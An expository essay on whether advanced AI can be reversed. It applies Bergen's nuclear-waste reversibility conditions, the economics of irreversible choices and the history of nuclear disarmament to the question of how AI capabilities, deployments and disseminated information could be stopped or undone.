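# Whether advanced AI can be reversed, and what reversal would require

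## What it means to reverse a technology

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs, trained on very large amounts of data, that write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks of many steps. Governments and companies argue over when to build and release these systems, and much of the argument is about whether people could take a system back if it proved harmful. Reversing a technology ordinarily means stopping it and undoing what it has done. With AI, that could refer to a skill that machines have acquired, a service that a company runs, or information that has left the service and reached the public.

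The ability to reverse can itself disappear. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argues that governments may lose the means to restrain AI before they have decided whether they want to. He recommends that they keep the choice open now, while doing so is fairly cheap. (Economists call the worth of keeping a choice open until better information arrives its quasi-option value.)

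### Two conditions

A worked-out account of reversibility comes from the study of nuclear energy. Jan Peter Bergen, who wrote his doctorate at Delft University of Technology, started from a proposal by his supervisor, Ibo van de Poel, to regard nuclear energy as a social experiment. Laboratory work cannot show all the risks of a new technology, so a society goes on learning about them while it uses the thing. It may then learn that going on would be irresponsible, and at that point the experimenter needs a way out. In *Reversible Experiments* (2016), Bergen requires two things of a reversible technology:

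1. People can stop its further development and deployment in society.
2. People can undo the undesirable outcomes of that development and deployment.

Both conditions must hold, and the American nuclear industry shows why the first is not enough. *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) describes how the industry's expansion had stopped by the end of the 1970s, as safety rules tightened, costs rose and private investors lost interest. Existing reactors kept running, and their spent fuel still needs a disposal site.

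### The case of buried nuclear waste

Bergen's main test case concerns that fuel. High-level nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years, and most countries with nuclear power plan to bury it. Under this plan, called geological disposal, engineers enclose the waste in durable containers, place them in tunnels deep in stable rock, pack clay and other barriers around them, and seal the tunnels. The goal is passive safety, which means the waste stays away from people without anyone having to look after it.

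Engineers could remove nuclear waste containers from a geological repository until it was sealed, and with more difficulty afterwards. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) summarizes a four-year project with contributors from 15 countries. It distinguishes retrievability, the ability in principle to recover waste from a repository, from reversibility, the ability in principle to go back on decisions taken while building one. The agency calls geological disposal "in principle always a reversible technology", since even long after closure a society with enough resolve, money and skill could dig the waste up. The effort and expense grow as the repository takes its final shape.

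Bergen reaches the opposite conclusion. Applying his conditions to this case, he finds that an authorised body could not reasonably switch from burial to something else if problems arose, and that burial does not exhaust the possibilities of undoing the hazards of the waste.

His answer about switching rests on path dependence, the idea from economic history that early and partly accidental choices narrow later ones. Each commitment, whether a law, a test site or a settled way of assessing risk, takes effort to undo. The commitments also support one another, so the chosen path becomes more attractive and the alternatives weaken. When switching has become very hard, the technology is locked in. In the United States the path began in 1957, when a committee of the National Research Council judged deep burial safe and feasible. The idea survived repeated failures. Officials proposed a demonstration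 site at Lyons, Kansas, in 1970 and dropped it two years later, partly because old oil and gas boreholes ran through the ground. They considered the seabed, ice sheets and outer space, and tried to introduce retrievable storage at the surface, which opponents defeated partly for fear that a cheap stopgap would become permanent. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred the commercial reprocessing of spent fuel, which left the country with more waste that would stay radioactive for longer, and so a greater need for a very long-lasting solution. Congress committed itself to burial in 1982 and five years later confined the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration gave up on Yucca Mountain in 2011, but burial remained the favoured method.

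Throughout this period the country never opened a civil repository. Bergen argues that commitment in budgets, statutes and habits of thought was enough to lock in a technology that hardly existed. This is the more contestable half of his case. No equally good alternative was available, so nobody can observe whether officials would have turned one down, and Bergen admits that he can't prove what they would have done. He replies that alternatives were missing partly because money and attention had gone to burial for decades, which makes lock-in plausible, and he claims little more than that.

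For the question about undoing, Bergen ranks four strategies by how near they come to starting over:

- Remediation removes the source of the problem and lets the system's own processes repair the rest.
- Reconstruction also removes the source, but people must then actively rebuild the earlier state.
- Containment leaves the source in existence and shields potential victims from it.
- Compensation makes amends to victims for harm that nobody managed to contain.

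Burying radioactive waste only contains it. The waste will eventually decay until it is harmless, but this will take far longer than any human institution has lasted, and Bergen does not count the decay as a human act of reversal.

Retrievability does little to change this. Lifting a container out of a tunnel moves the hazard but leaves the waste as radioactive as before. Retrieval would be much more useful if there were something better to do with the waste afterwards. Researchers are developing a process called partitioning and transmutation, which might cut the waste's hazardous lifetime to as little as 500 to 1,000 years. But the provisions for retrieval end when the repository closes, perhaps a century after the first containers go in, and waste already set in glass is hard to treat. The option to retrieve the waste may therefore expire at about the time it becomes useful. Bergen credits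 this point to an earlier critic, Yannick Barthe.

So the agency and Bergen can agree on nearly all the facts. The agency is thinking of containers in a tunnel and decisions within a building programme, while Bergen is thinking of a national commitment to one method, and of a hazard. His standard is also severe. He concedes that perfect containment would be just as safe as getting rid of the waste and says only that it would be less reversible, so a technology can fail his test and still be the safest one available.

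### Three things to reverse in AI

Bergen expected his conditions to apply to other fields with uncertain risks, including information technology, provided that someone works out what meeting them would require in each field. For AI, the first step is to specify what is being reversed. There are three possibilities, and the remark that a company can always switch its AI off applies to only one of them.

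A *capability* is something AI systems can do when asked, such as translating a contract or finding errors in program code. It would be reversed only when nobody could get any AI system to do it any more. A *deployment* is a particular system running for particular users, and its operator reverses it by ceasing to run or offer the system. *Disseminated information* is whatever has left a system and reached people or other machines, such as a text, a dataset, a discovery or a recipe. To reverse its spread, someone would have to make sure the recipients no longer had it.

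How much the different senses of reversal differ in practice for AI depends largely on who holds a model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that determines what the model does. Training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. Anyone with the file containing the weights and suitable hardware can then run the model. Barnett puts the weights of the leading downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running the finished model takes only a few.

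The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights, or entrusts them to chosen hosts, and lets other people use the model as a service. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads them can run the model themselves, and the developer cannot shut those deployments down. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for open-weight models, states that nobody can recall such a model after its release. The report adds that users can get around the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data.

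A capability can spread even when a model's weights are closed. In *distillation*, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. The developer does not need the teacher's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly improve on the best models, but it can make their abilities available to more people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models tend to lag the leading closed ones by only several months.

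A company that shuts down a service has shown that it can end a deployment. It takes separate evidence to establish whether the capability survives elsewhere and who still holds what the service produced.

### How completely, how fast, at what cost and by whom

Reversal is seldom all or nothing for any of the three objects. Bergen concluded that reversibility is "a matter of degree" and depends on what particular people in a particular setting can do. He gives the example of a partial reversal in France, where the state electricity company replaced the country's own gas-cooled reactor design with the pressurised-water type in the 1960s and 1970s, while the nuclear programme as a whole continued. An AI company can likewise withdraw one model, one of its functions, or one group of users' access, and leave everything else running. Anyone who claims that something is reversible ought to specify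 how much of it would be removed.

A definition of reversal should also specify how soon it must happen. Radioactive decay reverses contamination completely, but thousands of years too late. Information about a security weakness can do damage within days, so a remedy that takes a month may be thorough but fail to help the people already affected.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency asked only that "the amount of effort needed to reverse is reasonable". *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) gives a more formal version for collectives of AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps and here delegate work to one another. Suppose that such a collective dispatches deliveries and that one region is closed to traffic. An authorised supervisor has a set of possible interventions and a limited budget for responding. Each intervention *J* has a Risk(*J*), the worst-case probability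 over a fixed period that a delivery still enters the closed region, and a Service(*J*), the amount of useful delivery to other regions that continues. Under the paper's definition, the collective is reversible as long as the supervisor has at least one intervention with Risk(*J*) ≤ ε and Service(*J*) ≥ *u*, where ε is the highest acceptable risk and *u* the least acceptable service. The collective can therefore stay reversible as it grows even if old interventions stop working, provided that another suitable one replaces them each time.

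If the service floor *u* is above zero, shutting everything down does not meet the definition, however well it prevents the forbidden deliveries. But the definition covers less than Bergen's two conditions, because it concerns only the collective's power to produce an effect from now on. It does not cover a lorry that has already driven into the closed region.

Bergen notes that his conditions do not specify who would do the reversing. An "authorised body" makes sense for nuclear waste, which a few institutions control, but much less for genetically modified seed, which has no central manager. In this respect, closed models are more like the waste and open-weight models more like the seed. Reversal is also difficult between states because, as Barnett describes, a government that had deleted every copy of a dangerous model might have no way of proving it to its rivals. He lists fifteen ways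 in which governments could lose the option of restraint, and judges four of them reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. The last five include releasing a catastrophically dangerous model, and even just developing one. These are one researcher's assessments, not measurements, but they vary by pathway, which a blanket statement about "AI" would hide.

At the far end of this scale are technologies that no one could reverse. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls a hypothetical AI system "prepotent" if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far and if no group of humans then living could stop or reverse the change, even if they agreed unanimously. The paper distinguishes prepotent AI from AI that transforms the world just as deeply but whose effects people might still halt.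 The two could look equally impressive on the day of deployment.

### Stopping, restoring and compensating

"Undoing" commonly refers to three different actions. Stopping a system prevents further effects from it. Restoring brings back an earlier state, for instance by loading a saved copy of a file. Compensating offsets an effect when nobody can restore the earlier state, as a refund does. Stopping leaves past effects in place, and even a successful restoration may not reverse every effect. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) gives the example of a deleted public message that its readers may still remember. One action can also interfere with another. Bergen observes that partitioning and transmutation would do more than burial to undo the hazard of nuclear waste, but would require large and complex plants that might themselves become locked in.

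In a hypothetical case, a company hosts a closed model. On Monday a user gives the model the source code of a popular file-transfer program, and the model points out a flaw that would let an outsider read private files. On Tuesday the user publishes the flaw with working instructions for exploiting it. On Friday the company learns of this and switches the model off for everyone.

The company ended the deployment on its own, at once and for all users, which also hurts people who relied on the model for harmless work. But it has only stopped the service, and can restart it whenever it likes because it still has the weights.

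The capability has not changed since Monday. Other developers' models may be able to find the same sort of flaw, and someone who had saved enough of this model's answers could have trained a student model on them. If the company went further and erased the model's weights, it would remove one way to use the capability, and outsiders would have to take the company's word that no copy remained.

Friday's decision does not affect the published description. The user can delete the post, but people who read it on Tuesday still know what it said. Others can make that knowledge less useful. The program's maintainers can write a patch, which is reconstruction in Bergen's ranking because it removes the flaw, though only on machines whose owners install it. Administrators of unpatched machines can block outside connections, which is containment. A person whose files an intruder read on Wednesday may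 receive compensation, but no patch will make those files private again. If the maintainers had been using the same model to write and test their patch, the shutdown has slowed the repair.

If the model had been open-weight, even the part of the reversal that worked would have failed. The company could have closed its own service and removed the weights from its website on Friday, but anyone who had already downloaded a copy could have kept asking it about file-transfer programs.

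## What economics says about irreversible choices

A developer that cannot recall a model after release has to weigh possible mistakes beforehand, because it cannot correct them later by withdrawing the model. In the 1970s, economists began to work out how much the ability to reverse a choice should affect the decision, starting with cases about land.

### The irreversibility effect

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner might replace every uncertain quantity with its average and build if the average benefit exceeds the average cost. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible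 choices too often, even if they aren't averse to risk. Their method ignores the fact that a planner who keeps the forest can still build the road next year, knowing more, while one who has felled it can't go back after learning that it was worth keeping.

The *irreversibility effect* is the principle that people who expect to learn more before their later choices should make less irreversible commitments today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for it in the choices of experimental subjects. The effect can be quantified as the quasi-option value of waiting, which is how much more waiting is worth once the decision-maker takes the coming information into account.

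*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Even when the quasi-option value is positive, the gain from acting at once may be larger.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model. The model would earn 10 in each of two periods, and amounts in both periods count equally. There is a 30 percent chance that the model proves harmful, which the developer would learn between the periods. A harmful model earns nothing in the second period and costs 40, unless the developer withdraws it in time, which reduces the cost to zero.

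An irrevocable release earns 10 in period one. In period two it has a 0.7 chance of earning another 10 and a 0.3 chance of costing 40, so its expected earnings are 7 and its expected cost is 12. The release's expected value is therefore 10 + 7 − 12 = 5.

A developer that waits gives up the 10 it would have gained in period one. If it can learn whether the model is safe without releasing it, for instance because researchers are testing it in a laboratory, it releases in period two only if the model is safe, and waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it learns nothing, a release in period two would be worth 7 − 12 = −5, so it would never release, and waiting would be worth 0.

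A developer that can withdraw the model completely earns 10 in period one, then continues if the news is good and stops if it is bad. This strategy is worth 10 + 7 = 17.

| Choice | News arrives anyway | Only release produces the news |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable release | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting | 7 | 0 |
| Release with full withdrawal | 17 | 17 |

The quasi-option value of waiting is 7 when news arrives anyway, because the news raises the worth of waiting from 0 to 7. A developer that overlooked this would compare 5 with 0 and release. One that counted it would compare 5 with 7 and wait. (Finance has a related measure, the Dixit–Pindyck option value, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, warns that the two are different concepts. The finance measure compares the option to wait with a now-or-never choice, so here it would be 7 − 5 = 2.)

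If only a release can produce new information, even an irrevocable release is better than waiting. The developer cannot act on what it learns after such a release, but waiting would teach it nothing, and learning was the only reason to wait. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* says that if ignorance cannot be resolved "then there is nothing to be gained by delay". In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier similarly argues that, for genetically modified organisms, the irreversibility effect can disappear if only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

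With these payoffs, an irrevocable release is better than waiting in both columns if the chance of harm is below 25 percent, and worse in both if it is above 40 percent. Between those figures, the better choice depends on the source of the news.

Partial withdrawal can still be useful. If it removes a fraction *r* of the harm, release is worth 5 + 12*r*, which is better than waiting for free news once *r* exceeds one sixth. The required fraction rises with the stakes. If the potential harm is 400 instead of 40, withdrawal must remove about 92 percent of it before release is as good as waiting. A recall procedure that works well enough for an ordinary product may therefore be of almost no use when the potential harm is much larger.

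### Collingridge's dilemma

The example fixes in advance whether the developer can withdraw the model, but in practice withdrawal often becomes harder with time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could change it easily, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, economic and social life depend on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive.

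Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* that secondary schools adopting large language models (AI that produces text) might be unable to give them up, even if pupils were plainly learning less. By the time a school system has seen the effect on a whole cohort of pupils, it will have changed its homework, examinations and teachers' habits.

In the worked example, such a technology belongs in the right-hand column, where people learn only by releasing it, and the value of release falls from 17 towards 5 as withdrawal gets harder. With a potential cost of 400, it would fall to −103. People would learn nothing by waiting, and release could be ruinous, so it would be sensible to look for a safer way to learn. Collingridge advised favouring technologies and decisions that people can still correct at a late stage.

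The dilemma is harder for AI if people can learn about the harms only by using the technology widely. Two economic models of AI adoption make opposite assumptions about whether this is the case.

### If time brings the news

The MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may bring a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. After a disaster, sectors using the new technology suffer damage in proportion to its capabilities, and some of them cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, at the same rate regardless of how many sectors, if any, have adopted the technology.

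Their planner, who weighs benefits and damage for society as a whole, moves a sector to the new technology when

*N* − *O* > μλη × [ *O*/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − *N*)/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ].

In this slightly condensed notation, *N* and *O* are the sector's current output with the new and the old technology, and *D* is the damage at the new technology's present capability. The left side is today's gain from switching. The square bracket is the present value of the loss from being stuck with the new technology, which is the old output forgone for good plus the excess of damage over the new output. These two flows grow at rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ, and the planner discounts them at rate ρ. The bracket's weight rises with the probability that a disaster will come (μ), the rate at which it arrives (λ) and the probability that the sector cannot abandon the new technology (η).

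As μ falls, the planner allows adoption in the least dangerous sectors first and in the others later. Adoption is gradual and typically speeds up towards the end, when people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of a disaster at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assume that the disaster's expected arrival time is 20 years, that it would cause damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and that half the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8 percent.

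The paper's most surprising result is that a more productive technology should spread more slowly. This follows from the rule because damage grows along with capability, so a faster-growing technology does more harm to those who cannot leave it. The illustration uses a discount rate of 4 percent. With growth of 2.6 percent, permanent net damage that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 1/0.014, or about 71. With growth of 3.8 percent, the present value is 1/0.002, or 500. Faster growth also gives the distant future so much weight that a short delay loses little by comparison. The result holds only if damage is at least as large as the technology's output. If damage is small, faster growth speeds up adoption. The figure of 500 is high largely because the growth rate almost equals the discount rate. With a discount rate of 6 percent, the two present values would be about 29 and 45.

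The timetable also depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that the two technologies start at equal quality, which has little to do with danger. Nobody gains by switching at first, so the rule implies that no sector should switch for about 18 years in the slower-growth case and about 9 in the faster one. The wait would be shorter for a technology that started with a large advantage. The timetable therefore illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast for AI, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

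The rule depends heavily on reversibility. If η is zero, so that every sector can always switch back, the right side is zero and the planner adopts the new technology as soon as it is more productive. But in the model, a sector that switches back also escapes all damage at once. The model therefore covers stopping, Bergen's first condition, but treats undoing the harm, his second, as automatic. Many harms persist after their source stops. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) point out that climate change depends not just on current emissions but on the stock of carbon dioxide in the air, which lasts for about 120 years. An AI deployment that left a lasting stock of harm would call for caution even if its operator could switch it off in a minute.

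Private firms in the model adopt the technology too fast because they count only the part of the damage that falls on them. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-made disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. A separate tax for each sector could correct both problems, but the government would have to know a good deal about the damage in each. A uniform tax can slow adoption but cannot change which sectors adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date while the rest choose freely. In their model, some version of this policy is always better than leaving firms alone.

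### If use brings the news

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to the assumption, which he calls "lab learning", that knowledge accumulates at the same pace whatever anyone does. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he builds a two-period model in which people discover harm through use. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding this out in period one equals the share of possible adoption that takes place, from zero with no adoption to 100% with full adoption.

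Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 a period and, if it is harmful, causes damage of 40 a period, this time starting in period one. With a 30 percent chance of harm, each period's expected value is 10 − 12 = −2, and a planner who could not learn would not adopt AI. But if adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt fully. Adoption brings an expected loss of 2 in period one but reveals whether AI is harmful. In period two the planner keeps AI only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 7, so the total is 5. Adopting to learn remains worthwhile up to a 40 percent chance of harm.

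If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to balance learning against getting stuck, and a partial rollout can be best. At a 20 percent chance of harm, AI looks worthwhile from the start, and a planner with no prospect of learning would adopt it everywhere. One who can learn should begin with two thirds. At 27 percent AI looks like a bad bet, yet the planner should still try it on about 45 percent of the economy, because good news would justify going further. (With these payoffs, the formulas in the January 2024 draft would allow adoption up to a 67 percent chance of harm in the reversible case and 33 percent in the irreversible one. A sign error accounts for the 67. The 33 comes from leaving out a comparison with adopting nothing, which is already the better choice at about 29 percent.)

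Gans compares early adoption when learning is possible with early adoption when it isn't:

| Source of news | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | More early adoption | Less if AI looks worthwhile; more or the same if it does not |
| Laboratory or passing time | No change | Less if AI looks worthwhile; the same if it does not |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly belongs in the bottom right cell, and Gans reaches the same conclusion when he adopts their assumption. So the two papers agree on the logic but disagree about how people find out about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also suggest future work on whether early adoption helps learning.

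The answer probably differs from harm to harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well where a product behaves in use much as it does in the test, as with drugs and building materials, but badly where people change their behaviour in response. His example is again education, where a short trial might show that AI makes assessment harder and discourages students, but miss the personal tuition that becomes possible over the longer term. On this view, a developer can test before release whether a model gives usable instructions for an attack, but not how ten years of AI tutoring will affect a generation of pupils.

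Gans's case for speed also depends on harm being survivable and appearing quickly. He considers job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity threats, which he compares with the harms of earlier information technology. In his model, people learn of the harm from the damage it does. Raising that damage from 40 to 400 per period lowers the highest chance of harm at which reversible adoption is worthwhile from 40 percent to about 5 percent. If the harm takes longer to appear than the technology takes to become entrenched, rapid adoption leads to Collingridge's dilemma.

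In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), written for a wider audience, Gans accepts that the consequences of AI are likely to be hard to reverse. He recommends more small-scale experiments, instead of a pause, to find harms while the damage can still be limited. This is a sensible response to both models, provided the experiments are small, such as a trial in twenty schools. Publishing an AI model's weights doesn't meet that condition, even if few people download them at first, because the developer cannot end the trial.

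### Delay has irreversible costs too

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, though all these arguments treat it as the choice that keeps options open. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that, because time runs in only one direction, "any loss is, in a sense, irreversible". If a hospital delays a diagnostic system for two years and the system turns out to be good, the patients whose tumours it would have caught do not get those years back. A rule that forbids irreversible harm would then forbid both using the system and delaying it.

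Sunstein separates two ideas that are conflated in the word "irreversible". The first is option value, the worth of staying flexible while knowledge improves. The second is the loss of something distinctive or even unique that nothing else can make up for.

The objection defeats any argument that relies on the word "irreversible" alone, but the calculations above still hold because they already include the loss from waiting. In the worked example, the developer that waits loses 10 in period one and never recovers it. With that loss included, waiting is still the better choice in the left-hand column but the worse one in the right-hand column. A decision-maker therefore has to compare how large the losses on each side are, how long they last, and what anyone would learn in the meantime. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a short essay, adds that delay can miss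 a window altogether. Delay can be better than acting now only if the decision-maker expects to know more later or expects the action itself to improve. The same condition applies to Barnett's advice to preserve the option of restraining AI, which is worth most if governments use the time to learn more.

Many benefits of AI would still be available after a delay, minus what people missed in the meantime, while a sufficiently bad disaster would remove the benefits of every later period as well. But the formal models understate the harm of delay for some people. The household in Acemoglu and Lensman's model lives forever, so it still receives a benefit that arrives late, whereas a real patient may die before then.

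Losses of Sunstein's distinctive kind are the hardest to compare. Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in units of output, and a planner can always trade one unit for another. People who think a language or a species has value in itself will not accept that any amount of output makes up for losing it. Calculating a quasi-option value cannot settle that disagreement, because someone must first put a figure on the loss.

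### Can boundaries replace prediction?

The economic models depend on probabilities, which for advanced AI are largely guesses. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) propose an approach that doesn't use them. They argue that it is enough to prevent any single AI system from setting off something irreversible, so nobody has to prove that a system will always act correctly. They offer a theorem to support this.

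They first define a decision-maker's "decision-energy density" as the product of how many decisions it makes, how much each one matters and how widely each takes effect. Multiplying this by the fraction of its decisions that can alter the world without substantive outside reversal gives its "control mass". Whoever has the greatest control mass is in charge of the system. The theorem sets three conditions:

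- AI has no authority over decisions that would be very costly to reverse.
- AI does not directly control critical resources such as computing clusters, weapons or capital accounts.
- AI's authority to expand its own powers grows no faster than a small rate that outsiders fix and review.

Shu and Wei conclude that, under these conditions, every AI system's control mass stays below a fixed limit that is always lower than the leading human institution's control mass.

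The conclusion does not follow from the definitions. Suppose an AI system makes a million routine decisions a day, each with an impact of 1, and half of them take effect without review. A human board makes ten irreversible decisions a day, each with an impact of 1,000. If every decision takes effect in one place, the AI system's control mass is 500,000 and the board's is 10,000. The AI system has no irreversible authority, controls no critical resource and cannot expand itself, so all three conditions hold, yet it is in charge by Shu and Wei's measure. The conditions also do not keep its control mass below a fixed limit, because people may keep giving it more computing power, and even slow growth at a constant rate will eventually pass any limit.

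The proof avoids this difficulty by narrowing the claim partway through to control mass in the "sovereignty-relevant domain", where humans stay in charge "because they are required to authorize irreversible action". But that requirement just repeats the first condition, so the narrow version of the theorem is true because its conclusion is already assumed. The example of the board still refutes the broad version.

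Other parts of Shu and Wei's argument are stronger. They point out that rare failures accumulate. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, and the chances are independent, a million actions have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one. An organisation that looks only at its error rate per action could easily miss this. Shu and Wei also describe how firms weaken their own safeguards in small steps, each of which saves money. A firm first automates recommendations, then low-risk actions, then the handling of exceptions. Staff leave and procedures lapse, and returning the work to people becomes steadily more expensive. Shu and Wei acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated these dynamics for any industry.

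Withholding irreversible authority from AI is a reasonable design rule whether or not a theorem supports it, but applying it requires someone to predict and list which decisions would be hard to reverse. Shu and Wei's account of gradual delegation implies that the list would omit some of the most important ones, because each step of delegation looked easy to undo when the firm took it.

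## Historical cases of technologies given up

Societies have given up some technologies after decades of use, and these cases offer evidence on how far people can undo a capability. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case. A group of prominent American defence scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and concluded that it "cannot be undone", but Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, disagreed.

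### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if design work on nuclear weapons stopped and no new generation learned it, the weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints the argument with light editing.

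The argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can put explicit knowledge into words, equations or diagrams, so libraries can store it and anyone can copy it. Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners have not fully put into words and perhaps cannot, such as how to ride a bicycle. It lasts only as long as people practise and teach it. If it dies out, their successors must create it again, which may be no easier than it was the first time.

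When the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos began designing the first atomic bombs, most of the physics was already known. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that, once the laboratory had its nuclear material, assembling a bomb would be "easy and obvious". Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the technical staff had grown to around 3,000, largely because the practical engineering proved much harder than expected.

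MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers had some of the world's fastest computers and programs of up to a million lines of code. They said that even the best programs left out parts of the physics, and they considered a prediction of a bomb's explosive force "pretty good" if the test result came within 25 percent of it. They therefore also relied on judgment, which they had acquired by working beside senior colleagues and comparing their predictions with test results. A newcomer took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write this judgment down in a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

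Some of this testimony calls for caution because it came from opponents of a nuclear test ban, who had a reason to stress skills that only testing could maintain. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

The spread of the bomb provides a further check. If drawings and instructions were enough, countries that obtained them should have built bombs quickly.

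| Programme | What it started with | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A detailed diagram and description of an American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs | Took four years, slightly longer than the original; staff repeated the calculations and experiments |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory | Took five years; planners had expected a staff of under 400 for all atomic research, which grew to over 5,000 |
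| Pakistan | A proven Chinese design, according to American officials | Took several years to master a central part of it |
| Iraq | Published research, computer programs and much imported equipment | Had no weapon by 1991, after some fifteen years; lacked skilled staff |

Factors other than missing skills also affected these timetables. Each country had to produce its own fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), and an Israeli air raid in 1981 disabled the reactor from which Iraq may have intended to get plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore refuse to draw any conclusion of the form "it takes *x* years". They also report, as evidence on the other side, that the first test explosions of the overseas programmes all seem to have succeeded, and that three of the four countries that went on from atomic to hydrogen bombs after the United States did so faster than the Americans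 had.

They admit other limits too. Everyone now knows that the bomb works, and that knowledge by itself encourages and directs effort. The Soviet government moved from modest research to an all-out programme in 1945, after Hiroshima showed that a bomb was feasible. Engineers could bring relevant skills from civil nuclear power or conventional explosives. And a group that wanted only a crude weapon might need much less expertise than any of these national programmes developed.

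MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which would slow a country that tried to rearm and give others time to notice. In their 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they point out that American intelligence monitored even South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail. They do not think lost skills alone would keep the world disarmed. Governments would also have to control fissile material and come to see their interests differently.

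### Dismantling a whole complex

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Nick Ritchie (2023) extends the argument from designers' skills to everything that keeps a country nuclear-armed. He describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, institutions and meanings, which are the shared beliefs that make the weapons seem necessary and legitimate. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the links between these elements break, and harder still as the elements themselves disappear.

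Ritchie borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology but keep everything they would need to start again. In strong decline, the equipment is gone, the experts have died or moved on, and restarting would be closer to inventing the technology again.

The United States tried to hold one part of its nuclear weapons complex in weak decline. It stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, and from 1993 a presidential directive required officials to be able to resume testing within 24 to 36 months. They kept staff at the Nevada test site, ran exercises and maintained a list of retired experts. A 2021 report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded that the country would struggle to meet its deadlines, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment was no longer in use. A former associate director of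 Los Alamos, quoted by Ritchie, said that the testing process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

The record on design skills is more mixed. Linton Brooks, then head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, said in Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from concept to service would fit on one bus. But according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, new experiments and supercomputers have helped the laboratories recruit and train another generation. The government chose to pay for this. Ritchie argues that a weapons complex survives only through such choices, and that a country that had decided to disarm would find it hard to keep making them.

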